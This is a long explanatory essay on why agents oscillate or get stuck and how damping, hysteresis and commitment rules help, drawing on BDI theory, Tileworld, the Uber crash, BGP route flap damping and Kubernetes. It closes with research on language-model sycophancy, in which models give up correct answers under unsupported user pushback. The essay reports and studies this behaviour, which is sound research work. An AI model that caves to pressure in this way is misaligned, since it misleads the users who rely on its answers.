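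Jiang and colleagues tried a milder deletion on runs in which the model had started to repeat itself. They removed the earlier drafts and feedback but kept the current draft and its list of errors. Llama 3.1 8B was then 42 percentage points more likely to write something new in the next round, and GLM-4 9B was 49 points more likely. But their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 22% and 8%. With other models and tasks, removing the history sometimes made repetition much more common.

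A log of rejected options would keep the useful part of the history without the text that the agent tends to copy. For the shop, one line might be "free shipping at exactly $50: passes A, breaks B". The closest evidence comes from Gumaan's experiment, in which a short description of each failure roughly halved repetition but didn't raise the number of solved tasks. That experiment dealt with failed calls, though, and a log should help more with oscillation, where the agent needs to know which option broke which test.

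### Interrupting the loop

Liu and colleagues built a loop detector for SWE-agent that monitors the agent from outside. When the agent repeats a cycle of actions without progress, the detector removes the latest step from the transcript and adds an instruction to summarise what is failing and "choose one decisive next step". It also flags when the agent skips a stage, such as testing, or spends too long on one.

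They tested the detector on 86 cases in which the agent had persistently got stuck.

| Model | Cases | Runs with a loop | Bugs fixed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 100% → 6% | 12% → 35% | 38 → 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 100% → 0% | 9% → 22% | 41 → 28 |
| Devstral-small | 46 | 100% → 9% | 11% → 18% | 100 → 40 |

The detector saves many steps and adds less than ten milliseconds of delay. The other gains are harder to judge. The detector deletes looping steps from the transcript, so some of the drop in loops may come from the deletion itself. It also counts plain repetition as a loop, so the table doesn't show how well it works on oscillation alone.

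The comparison of fixed bugs also favors the detector. Without it, a bug counted as fixed only if the agent fixed it in all of two or three runs, while with it, one run was enough. An agent that fixes a certain bug half the time will fix it in both of two runs only a quarter of the time, so a single run with a useless detector would appear to double its success. Getting out of a loop also only gives the agent more time, and it still has to find the fix. Even taken at face value, the results show an increase from about 9 fixed bugs to 19 of the 86.

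### Knowing when to stop

Most harnesses already have a crude stopping rule, such as IDE-Bench's limit of 100 steps. A tighter limit would save money but can cut off good work. Three-quarters of IDE-Bench runs finished within 30 steps, but a 30-step limit would have interrupted more than half of the runs by Claude Opus 4.5, which typically used all 100 steps and solved 86% of the tasks at least once in five attempts.

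A repeated version of the code or text is a better sign that an agent is stuck than a high step count. In the setting Wang-Lin and colleagues studied, where the agent has no memory or randomness, one exact repeat proves that it will never escape the loop. A repeat is still a bad sign in agents with memory or randomness, though it isn't proof. Jiang and colleagues looked at runs that were unfinished after four revisions and compared those that had only repeated earlier drafts with those that had never repeated one. After adjusting for the size of the remaining error and other differences, they found that the repeaters' odds of success in the last four revisions were about 95% lower. For a run that would otherwise have a 30% chance of success, that means a chance of about 2%.

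The harness also has to decide which version to keep when it stops. Keeping the version that passed the most tests is safer than keeping the latest one, because a cycle may alternate between working and broken code. In the shop example, the two versions each pass one test, so the agent should show the user both tests and ask which one is right.

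## When should an agent keep to a plan, and when should it reconsider?

A coding agent that re-examined its whole plan after every error message would get little work done, but one that never re-examined it would carry on after the plan had stopped making sense. Philosophers studied this problem in people, and computer scientists later applied the philosophers' answers to machines.

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman (1987) treats an intention as part of a larger plan that the agent fills in over time. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he restates the theory and asks why people decide anything in advance instead of waiting until they have to act. One reason is that they may not have enough time to think when the moment comes. Another is that they need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions.

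Suppose Bratman intends to fly home on Sunday evening and to meet a friend that afternoon. Because of the flight, he needs a way to get to the airport, and the meeting rules out the afternoon limousine, so he only has to compare a taxi with a bus. If he reconsidered the flight, he would also have to reconsider the taxi, the meeting and his wife's plan to pick him up.

### Is it irrational to keep a plan one would no longer choose?

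The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, a judgment based on what the agent knows so far. He saw no general reason to act on that judgment if it turns out to be wrong. On this view, an agent makes a mistake when it carries out a plan it would drop on reflection.

Bratman replies that reflection takes time and effort, so an agent can be right not to reconsider even when reconsidering would change its mind. Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, and finds that the tickets cost a little more than expected. They might prefer the concert if they thought it through again, but the improvement might not be worth the effort.

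An agent can't know whether reconsidering a plan is worthwhile without doing the thinking, so it has to rely on habits, and Bratman judges a habit by its long-run results. Suppose that rethinking plans for an evening uses up 2 units of value, and that doing so after a small price rise yields a plan better by 10 units one time in ten. The average gain is then only 1 unit, so a habit of ignoring small price rises does better. If rethinking after the price triples yields such a plan half the time, the average gain is 5 units, and the agent should reconsider.

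J. J. C. Smart's criticism of moral rules raises a harder objection. If a rule is justified only by its good results, following it when breaking it would clearly be better looks like "rule-worship". The same seems true of a habit of sticking to plans. Bratman answers that the habit covers only unclear cases. When reconsidering would obviously lead to a better result, the agent has to reconsider, unless it has a special reason to distrust its own judgment. Users may have such a reason to distrust the judgment of some language models, since Gemma overreacted to opposing advice even from advisers no more accurate than a coin toss.

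The philosopher Edward McClennen wanted agents to commit more firmly to their plans. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill but do no lasting harm. By the afternoon you will know whether you have the money, so drinking will gain you nothing. But if you foresee that you won't drink, you can't form the intention. McClennen recommends a policy of carrying out such intentions, because people with that policy get the million. Bratman thinks a reasonable person would not drink.

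Bratman suggests that the firmer policy of keeping to plans may suit machines. A designer can build in the rule with the best long-run results, even if it sometimes makes the machine keep an obviously bad plan. The machine doesn't have to find the rule convincing each time.

### Rules for dropping a goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, turned part of Bratman's theory into logic by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, restate the rule. An agent committed to a goal believes that it hasn't yet achieved it, wants to achieve it, and continues to want this until it believes one of three things:

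- it has achieved the goal
- the goal is impossible
- the reason for the goal no longer holds

Cohen and Levesque call a commitment without the last condition fanatical.

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines three similar strategies for agents with beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it stops believing success is possible, and an open-minded agent gives up when it no longer has the goal. The table applies these strategies to a writing assistant that intends to cut a text to 150 words.

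| What the assistant learns | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text now has 150 words | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| The compulsory disclaimers alone take 180 words | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Nobody needs a short text any more | Continues | Continues | Stops |

An agent can also mix the strategies. Rao and Georgeff describe an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means, so it can change its goal but doesn't keep looking for a better way to reach it.

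These rules prevent an agent from dropping a goal just because another looks slightly better. Whether they prevent thrashing depends on the reason for the goal. If the assistant is aiming for 150 words because the user's latest message asked for a shorter text, that reason no longer applies once the user asks for more detail, and the assistant may oscillate as before. If the reason is that the website has room for only 150 words, it still applies after the user asks for more detail, so the assistant can add detail within the limit or ask whether the limit has changed.

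Rao and Georgeff prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. This result is weaker than it sounds, because they assume that the agent drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, and that every agent eventually drops its intentions. They point out that the proof doesn't depend on whether the agent ever acts on its intention.

Agents that share a plan need another rule. Levesque and colleagues imagine two drivers, one leading the other home. If the leader realises that he doesn't know the way, he has to drop the goal, but the individual rule lets him speed off without telling the driver behind. If the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way. Under their definition of joint commitment, a driver who learns that the goal has been achieved or is impossible must still make sure the other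 driver knows.

### Bold and cautious agents

None of these rules specifies how often an agent should check whether its plan is still good. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff studied this in 1991 with a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette had described a year earlier in *Introducing the Tileworld*. Holes appear on the grid and later disappear, and the agent scores points by dealing with them in time. The agent's effectiveness is its score divided by the highest score it could have achieved.

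A bold agent completes its plan before making a new one, while a cautious agent replans before every step. Kinny and Georgeff found that commitment can make an agent more effective. They also tested bold agents that replanned early only after a relevant event, such as the target hole disappearing or a nearer one appearing. These agents did better than bold agents that ignored events.

Schut and Wooldridge later ran a similar comparison in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, using a 20-by-20 grid where an agent scored by reaching holes. Each hole lasted between 240 and 960 ticks of the world's clock, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 ticks. They varied how fast this clock ran relative to the agent's and how many time steps planning took, with 25 trials in each condition.

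When planning took no time, bold agents did better in worlds that changed slowly. Cautious agents did better once the world's clock ran about 28 times as fast as the agent's. At that speed, a hole lasts only 9 to 34 of the agent's steps, so a bold agent may walk a long way to a hole that has already disappeared. When a plan took four steps to make, the cautious agent's performance dropped the most, because it could move in only one step out of five.

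Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent that decides for itself when to replan. At each step, it estimates how many holes have appeared since it last planned, and continues towards its target only if

distance to target < average distance to a square ÷ estimated number of new holes

For example, when the average distance is 10 and two new holes have probably appeared, the agent continues if its target is less than 5 away. Otherwise it looks for a closer hole.

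When planning took no time, this agent outperformed both others however fast the world changed. When planning was slowest, it scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. It replanned more often in faster worlds and when planning took longer. Schut and Wooldridge attribute the effect of longer planning to the greater chance that the world changes while the agent is planning.

The researchers gave the adaptive agent the rate at which holes appeared, so it didn't have to learn how fast its world changed. The rate stayed constant during each run. The researchers proposed reinforcement learning as a way for agents to find such rates themselves.

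In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack used a richer Tileworld in which the agent also had to refuel, build stockpiles and match the shapes of tiles to holes. Her agents used a filter she designed with Bratman and David Israel. The filter ignores new options that conflict with the current plan unless they seem important enough to override it. Pollack tested 14 strengths of commitment at 11 speeds, with 51 runs of 80,000 ticks in each condition.

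The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every speed, though the difference could have been chance in the slowest and fastest worlds. The advantage was largest at middle speeds. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has plenty of time to consider them. As the world speeds up, the time saved by ignoring options becomes more valuable, but each missed opportunity also does more harm. Beyond a certain point, extra commitment brought no further benefit.

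In Schut and Wooldridge's fast-changing worlds, cautious agents overtook bold ones when planning took no time, whereas Pollack's least committed agent had to interrupt its work to weigh up each change. This difference may explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict.

### Two switching points

An agent that does reconsider still has to decide how much better a new plan must be. Let C be the cost of switching, g the new plan's advantage per step and n the number of steps for which the agent expects that advantage to last. The agent gains gn by switching and pays C, so it should switch only if

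g × n > C, or g > C/n

Suppose a coding agent has two plans, A and B. Switching between them takes 30 minutes of rework, and ten steps remain. If g is the agent's estimate of how many minutes B saves per step, it should switch from A to B when g is above 3 and from B to A when g is below −3. Otherwise, it should keep its current plan. If g drifts between −2 and 2, an agent that follows this rule will never switch, while one that ignores the rework and always picks the plan that seems faster will switch every time g changes sign.

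This is hysteresis, with the gap between the two switching points based on how long each switch takes. The points needn't be equally far from zero. If the agent saves a copy of its work on A before leaving it, returning might take only 10 minutes, and the lower point moves up to −1.

The hardest quantity to estimate is n, the number of steps the saving will last, and contradictory feedback makes it easy to overestimate. Suppose B seems to save 4 minutes per step and the agent expects this to last for ten steps. It spends 30 minutes switching to save 40. If the user reverses the instructions after two steps, the agent has saved only 8 minutes, for a net loss of 22. An agent that has already seen several reversals should therefore use a smaller n. If n is 2, it would switch only for a saving of more than 15 minutes per step.

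### Why uncertainty widens the gap

The rule so far assumes that the agent has to decide now. Often it can also wait and see how the advantage develops.

Suppose changing suppliers would cost a factory 30. The new supplier would save it 4 on the next delivery, and then either 7 or 1 on each of the ten deliveries after that, with equal probability. If the factory switches now, its expected gain is 4 + 40 − 30 = 14. If it waits for one delivery, it can switch only if the saving turns out to be 7, which would gain it 70 − 30 = 40. Otherwise it stays and gains nothing. Its expected gain from waiting is therefore 20, so waiting is better. If the saving were certain to stay at 4, waiting would gain it only 10, and switching now would be better.

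The economist Avinash Dixit worked out the consequences in 1989 for a firm that can enter and leave a market. Suppose that in his model the firm pays 4 to enter and nothing to leave, makes one unit a year at a cost of 1, and faces an interest rate of 2.5%. The table compares a firm that expects the price to stay the same with one that faces random price changes of about 10% a year, up or down.

| | Enters when the price is above | Leaves when the price is below |
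|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Random changes of about 10% a year | 1.47 | 0.77 |

Without uncertainty, the firm needs an extra 0.10 a year to cover the interest on its entry cost, so the gap is 0.10. Uncertainty widens the gap to 0.70. A firm already in the market will keep operating at a price of 0.80, losing 0.20 a year, because the price may recover, and if the firm had left, it would have to pay another 4 to return.

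A simpler version of the model gives a formula for the gap. Suppose the advantage g changes at random by a typical amount s per step, a switch costs C in either direction, and the agent cares equally about all future steps. Let G be how much better off the agent is on B than on A. In the range where it doesn't switch, the gain from being on B and the random changes in g have to balance:

g + (s²/2) × G″ = 0

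Here G″ is the curvature of G. At the best switching point h, G equals C and its slope is zero, since otherwise the agent could do better by switching slightly earlier or later. Solving this gives 2h³/(3s²) = C, or

h = (1.5 × s² × C)^(1/3)

With s at 1 and the switching cost C at 18, the agent should switch at an advantage of 3 and switch back at −3. Making C eight times as large only doubles these thresholds, to 6 and −6, and making it one-eighth as large only halves them. So when the advantage changes at random, the agent should wait for a noticeable margin even if C is small.

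Waiting is valuable only if the agent learns something from it. The factory could see the new supplier's prices without buying anything. But a learner with bandit feedback sees only the results of the option it chooses, so it learns nothing about the other option by waiting.

Uncertainty isn't always a reason to keep a project, either. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) models a firm whose research may or may not produce a discovery. As in Dixit's model, the firm requires extra profit before investing. But it may then abandon the research quickly as its prospects worsen, sometimes while it still expects a profit.

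### How much evidence is enough?

When feedback is noisy and the right answer is fixed, the agent has to decide how many reports to collect before acting. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, Wald (1945) proposed that an investigator choose in advance what risk of error to accept, then collect cases until the evidence is strong enough.

The test, which Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) sets out in full, uses a ratio:

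R = probability of the reports if B is right ÷ probability of the reports if A is right

Let a be the accepted risk of choosing B when A is right, and b the accepted risk of choosing A when B is right. The agent chooses B when R reaches (1 − b)/a, chooses A when R falls to b/(1 − a), and otherwise asks for another report. If both risks are 5%, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19.

The reports in the first section are independent and 75% accurate, so a report for B multiplies R by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a report for A divides it by 3. The agent waits until one answer is three reports ahead. If the reports arrive in the order B, A, B, B, B, then R goes 3, 1, 3, 9, 27, and the agent chooses B after the fifth report.

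This agent needs 5.6 reports on average and is wrong 3.6% of the time. An agent that always collects the same number of reports and follows the majority needs 11 to be about as accurate. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average.

An agent can also use the ratio to decide how much weight to give pushback. If a user asks "Are you sure?" equally often after right and wrong answers, the question leaves R unchanged, even if the user asks it ten times in a row. Repeating an argument adds little evidence, because the repetitions aren't independent.

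An agent that has already chosen an answer can use a similar count to decide when to switch. Suppose it caps its current answer's lead at three and switches only when the other answer is three ahead. If the right answer stays the same, a run of wrong reports will make it switch only about once in 2,200 reports. If the right answer changes, it will switch after about 11 reports on average. The agent that had counted forty reports without a cap needed about forty more to switch.

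The test requires a good estimate of how accurate the reports are. It also works only for questions that evidence can settle, so it doesn't apply to the conflict between the marketing manager and the lawyer.

### Past effort and future costs

A sunk cost is a resource that the agent has already spent and can't recover. Continuing with a plan because of its sunk costs is an error, since they will be the same whatever the agent does next. An outside observer may not be able to tell this error from justified persistence.

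Suppose a coding agent has spent six hours on plan A and needs two more to finish. Plan B would take three hours from scratch. The agent should stay with A, because two hours is less than three. The six hours matter only because they produced useful code. If the agent then discovers a flaw that raises the remaining work on A to five hours, it should switch to B. If it stays with A to avoid wasting the first six hours, it will finish two hours later than it would with B.

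A switching cost is also sunk once the agent has incurred it. If an agent has spent 30 minutes changing to plan B, its reason to stay with B is the further 30 minutes it would take to go back, not the 30 minutes already spent. Similarly, Dixit's firm is right to put up with small losses because if it left, it would have to pay the entry cost again to return. If it could return for free, it would not have this reason to stay.

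An agent can separate the effort it has already made from the future consequences of its choice by imagining that a newcomer takes over the project exactly as it stands, with the same unfinished code and the same promises to other people. The newcomer has put no work into the project but faces the same consequences of continuing or stopping. If the newcomer would continue, the original agent should too.

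The promises belong in this test because breaking them causes problems later. Bratman points out that people are more willing to make plans with someone who rarely reconsiders plans. A person who cancels lunch whenever something slightly better comes up will get fewer invitations.

An agent can also make the opposite error of ignoring the value of work it has already done. If the coding agent compares plan A's total of eight hours with plan B's three, it will abandon A with only two hours of work left. If a third plan then appears that takes two and a half hours, the same comparison will make the agent switch again, even if B is nearly finished.

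## What has damping cost in real systems?

A factory manager choosing a supplier can usually wait for more evidence, but a car travelling at 43 mph covers about 60 feet during a one-second wait.

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg (KPBS, 2019), in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline of the crash based on the car's own records.

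| Seconds before impact | The system's label for her | The path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
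| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. But whenever the label changed, the system ignored the earlier positions and treated her as a new object. A single position gives no speed, so it usually predicted she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for the system to record several positions, it predicted she would follow her lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do.

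The system's label for Herzberg oscillated, but her positions led steadily across the road. Keeping those positions when the label changed would have given the system evidence that something was crossing. That might not have been enough, because the system did not by default predict that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the movement of someone it had consistently labelled a pedestrian, and it never labelled Herzberg as one.

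### One second without braking

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system could check the hazard and look for a way round it, or the human operator could take over. But the system did not warn the operator until the second was over, 0.2 seconds before impact.

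After the delay, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent a crash. By then hard braking could not prevent one, so the system planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Full braking from the moment the system recognised the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to under 20 mph, by a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the system needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking of 7 m/s², which was longer than it had left. Removing only the one-second wait would therefore have helped much less.

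The car, a Volvo, also had its manufacturer's emergency braking, but this was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies told investigators that the radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, its system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but the result suggests that prompt, hard braking could have made a large difference even that late.

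The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against the complacency that automation can cause. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The changing labels and delayed braking were only part of the explanation, though the NTSB found that the limits on emergency braking had made testing more dangerous.

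Uber changed the system before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It no longer waited before braking, could brake hard even if that would only soften a crash, and could increase braking four times as fast. In Uber's simulation of the accident, the new software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The simulation can't show how much the retained history helped, because Uber had changed several things at once.

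Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the wait. But it had also lowered its top testing speed from 45 mph to 25 mph after the accident, so the original worry may still have been justified at higher speeds.

### Route flap damping

Damping can also cut off a working internet connection. The internet consists of separate networks whose routers exchange messages about which addresses they can reach and by what path. A faulty link can make a route disappear and reappear repeatedly, which engineers call flapping. Each change makes other routers recalculate their routes. In the 1990s this work overloaded some routers, and their failures caused more route changes.

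*BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan, 1998) describes a remedy that was already in use. (BGP, the Border Gateway Protocol, is the set of rules for these messages.) A router keeps a penalty score for each route. The score goes up by 1 whenever a neighbour withdraws the route, and otherwise halves over each half-life. If the score is above a threshold when the route comes back, the router suppresses the route, meaning it doesn't use it, until the score falls below a second, lower threshold. Using two thresholds in this way applies hysteresis to the route's record of instability.

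In one of their examples, a route fails four times per half-life. Between failures, the score shrinks to 84% of its value, so it is 1 after the first failure, 0.84 + 1 = 1.84 after the second and 1.55 + 1 = 2.55 after the third. The score would level off at about 6.3. The table combines this example with their sample settings, which are a cutoff of 1.25, a reuse threshold of 0.5, a half-life of five minutes and a maximum wait of 15 minutes.

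| Failures so far | Penalty score | Wait if the route now stays up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | None |
| 2 | 1.84 | 9 minutes |
| 3 | 2.55 | 12 minutes |
| 4 | 3.14 | 13 minutes |
| 6 | 4 (the maximum) | 15 minutes |

(For simplicity, the score shrinks at the same rate here whether the route is up or down.)

By design, a route that fails once comes back without delay. Routers also act on every withdrawal immediately, so any delay affects only a route's return. Delaying a withdrawal would lose the traffic sent along the dead route, but when a return is delayed, traffic can often take another path.

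### One failure that looks like many

Mao, Govindan and colleagues showed in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (2002) that a single failure can also trigger suppression. Suppose five routers are all connected to one another, and router 1 loses its link to a destination. The others have backup routes through each other, but these all depend on router 1 and no longer work. The routers take time to detect this.

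An outside router connected only to router 5 receives the results of this search. Router 5 first announces a route through routers 2 and 1, then one through 2, 3 and 1, then one through 3, 4, 2 and 1. Finally it withdraws the route. Under Cisco's default settings, each change of path adds 500 to the penalty and a withdrawal adds 1,000, so the total comes to almost 2,500, which is above the cutoff of 2,000. Even if router 1's link is repaired soon afterwards, the outside router won't use the route until the penalty has fallen to 750. With Cisco's half-life of 15 minutes, this takes about 26 minutes.

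In simulations of larger groups of connected routers, one failure followed by one repair could keep a working route out of use for up to an hour. Without damping, the route was back within 30 seconds. Mao and colleagues also simulated a fragment of the real internet, where false suppression occurred in 11 of 50 runs. They searched one day of real routing records and found 8,533 message sequences that could have triggered false suppression, but they didn't establish how often it happened.

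The penalty was supposed to measure how unstable a route was, but it counted messages, and one failure can produce many of them. In the example, each new route was longer than the last until none was left, whereas a route that really flaps keeps disappearing and returning.

Mao and colleagues therefore proposed selective damping, which adds to the penalty only when the direction of change reverses, for example when a route gets worse and then better. In their simulations, this removed the false suppression and needed at most eight extra messages to suppress a route that really was flapping. Selective damping would require routers to send information about their preferences, which BGP messages did not then include.

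Many network operators simply turned damping off. Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014), in *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, recommended a smaller change, which was to keep the method but raise the cutoff. Instead of the usual 2,000 or 3,000, operators should use at least 6,000, or at least 12,000 if they want to be cautious. These figures come from a week of measurements:

| Cutoff | Routes suppressed | Reduction in update messages |
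|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.2% | 47% |
| 6,000 | 1.3% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 0.2% | 11% |

RIPE, a forum for European network operators, reports somewhat higher shares of suppressed routes, 14% with a cutoff of 2,000 and 2.1% with 6,000. By either count, raising the cutoff to 6,000 spares most of the routes that the lower cutoff would suppress and keeps about two-fifths of the benefit. This works because a few routes produce a large share of the messages. Pelsser and colleagues cite measurements in which 3% of routes produced 36% of them.

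The higher cutoff makes false suppression rarer, but damping still counts messages instead of reversals. Pelsser and colleagues also advised manufacturers not to change their default settings, to avoid disrupting existing networks. An operator who never adjusted the cutoff would therefore have kept the old one.

### Adding servers quickly and removing them slowly

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on groups of computers, delays its response in only one direction. It can start more copies of a website's program when traffic rises and shut some down when traffic falls. If traffic fluctuates, Kubernetes can end up continually starting and stopping copies.

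According to Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, the autoscaler checks the load every 15 seconds by default and calculates

copies needed = current copies × current load per copy ÷ target load per copy

rounded up to a whole number. Ten copies running at 90% of their capacity with a target of 60% therefore become 15. The autoscaler ignores differences of up to 10% from the target. Beyond that, it adds copies without waiting, but before removing any, it looks back over the last five minutes and keeps the highest number it calculated in that time.

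Suppose traffic alternates every minute between needing 10 copies and needing 20. An autoscaler without a delay would keep starting and stopping ten copies. With the default settings, it goes up to 20 and stays there, because the last five minutes always include a need for 20. Delaying moves in one direction is enough to stop the oscillation, since each cycle requires moves in both. An autoscaler that instead waited before adding copies and used the lowest recent number could also stop oscillating, but it would stay at 10 copies, which is too few half the time.

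The best direction to delay depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a change in traffic is real, D the cost of waiting if it is real and F the cost of acting if it isn't. If waiting would reveal whether the change is real, the autoscaler should act immediately when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × F, or

p > F/(D + F)

An online shop might lose $1 in sales for every minute it is one copy short, while a spare copy costs 1 cent for five minutes. When traffic seems to rise, waiting five minutes to add a copy costs $5 if the rise is real, and adding one needlessly costs 1 cent. The autoscaler should therefore add it immediately if there is more than a 0.2% chance that the rise is real. When traffic seems to fall, waiting five minutes to remove a copy wastes at most 1 cent, but removing one that is still needed costs $1 if a replacement takes a minute to start. The autoscaler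 should therefore remove it immediately only if there is more than a 99% chance that it is no longer needed.

The Kubernetes design proposal *Configurable scale up/down velocity for HPA* (2019) makes a similar argument for important websites, where adding copies needlessly is acceptable and removing them should be slow. (HPA stands for horizontal pod autoscaler, and a pod is roughly one running copy.) But for some data-processing jobs, it suggests waiting before adding copies too, so that a short burst of work doesn't trigger a large expansion.

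The autoscaler applies the same preference when measurements conflict or are missing. If it calculates five copies from processor use and eight from memory use, it chooses eight. If it can't read one of the two, it can still add copies based on the other, but it won't remove any.

### What to remember and what to let through

A delay is most useful when the system collects information while it waits. Uber's software discarded the positions that would have shown a person crossing the road. Routers kept a history but reduced it to a single number, so one failure with many after-effects looked the same as many failures. A better record would keep the observations themselves, or at least their direction, even when the system changes how it interprets them. The Kubernetes autoscaler keeps its history in memory, so a restart can erase it, and the autoscaler may then change the number of copies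 immediately. The proposal accepts this risk because restarts should be rare.

A system also needs a way to act on urgent evidence without the delay. By default, Kubernetes adds pods and internet routers withdraw routes without waiting. Uber's rule did nearly the opposite. It let the car slow down gently at any time but made it wait one second before braking hard. The rule had a reason, since braking hard for a false alarm is also dangerous, but a lost second does the most harm in a real emergency.

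Uber relied on the operator to act during that second. This could have worked only if she was already watching the road, because the alarm came too late to help. Restoring a repaired internet route can also depend on a person. Villamizar and colleagues suggest that network operators clear penalties by hand when another operator can show that a problem has been fixed. They also suggest suppressing a route less readily when it has no alternative, which protects a site from being cut off and doesn't rely on anyone noticing the problem.

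Attackers can also exploit damping. Pelsser and colleagues note that an attacker can fake flapping so that routers suppress a victim's route. An exception that lets urgent cases skip the delay could be open to similar abuse if claiming urgency were enough to qualify.

Designers can look for such problems before a delay affects anyone. Pelsser and colleagues suggest a test mode in which routers calculate penalties but don't suppress any routes, so operators can see which sound routes a given cutoff would have blocked.

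## Can language models be made steadier without becoming stubborn?

A language model that never changed its answer would have a cave rate of zero, but it would also keep every mistake, however good the evidence against it. A low cave rate is therefore not enough by itself. The goal is selectivity, which means keeping an answer when the pushback contains no evidence but changing it when there is evidence against it. Measuring selectivity also requires the updating rate, the share of wrong answers that a model corrects after seeing evidence for the right one.

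Suppose a chatbot scores how convincing each challenge to its answer is, and changes the answer if the score is above a threshold. Challenges without evidence score 0 on average. Challenges with evidence average 1 if the chatbot is poor at telling the two kinds apart, or 3 if it is good at it. Scores for each kind are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average score for evidence | Threshold | Cave rate | Updating rate |
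|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 31% | 69% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 7% | 31% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7% | 93% |

Raising the threshold cuts caving from 31% to 7%, but it also cuts updating from 69% to 31%. This damping would look like a big improvement on a test that measured only caving. The chatbot in the last row caves just as rarely and still updates, because it is better at distinguishing evidence from pushback.

Some tests of remedies can't distinguish a steadier model from a stubborn one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) measures sycophancy by how often a model picks a wrong answer that the user suggested, and ability by its accuracy on ordinary exam questions. A model that ignored every suggestion, including the correct ones, could get the best possible result on the sycophancy test without losing any accuracy on the exam questions.

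### Claims from users and from other sources

Models may defer to users in particular, or to any claim they are shown. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, using two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took exam questions each model had answered correctly and added one sentence supporting a plausible wrong option. The sentence came from the user, an acquaintance of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

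All of these sources could change the models' answers. A user's bare claim had more effect than an acquaintance's, but far less than an expert's or a reference work's. When the researchers gave a source a track record of 20%, 50% or 90%, the models followed it more often the better the record was. A result from the lookup tool was especially persuasive, and for most models, a user's report of such a result was nearly as persuasive. In another test, the user backed one wrong option and a source such as a professor backed a different one. Models that changed their answer usually sided with whichever of the two seemed more trustworthy.

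Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the audience mattered. They told a model either that the user would see its answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions. A control task checked that the models weren't ignoring the instructions. In one version, a choice called RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while SAFE earned 0.4 points either way. The models took the audience into account when points depended on it.

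### Do models agree in order to please?

An older account explains sycophancy as approval-seeking. People tend to give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, and developers train models on those ratings. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) gives this account, noting that the ratings favour agreeable replies over accurate ones that challenge the rater.

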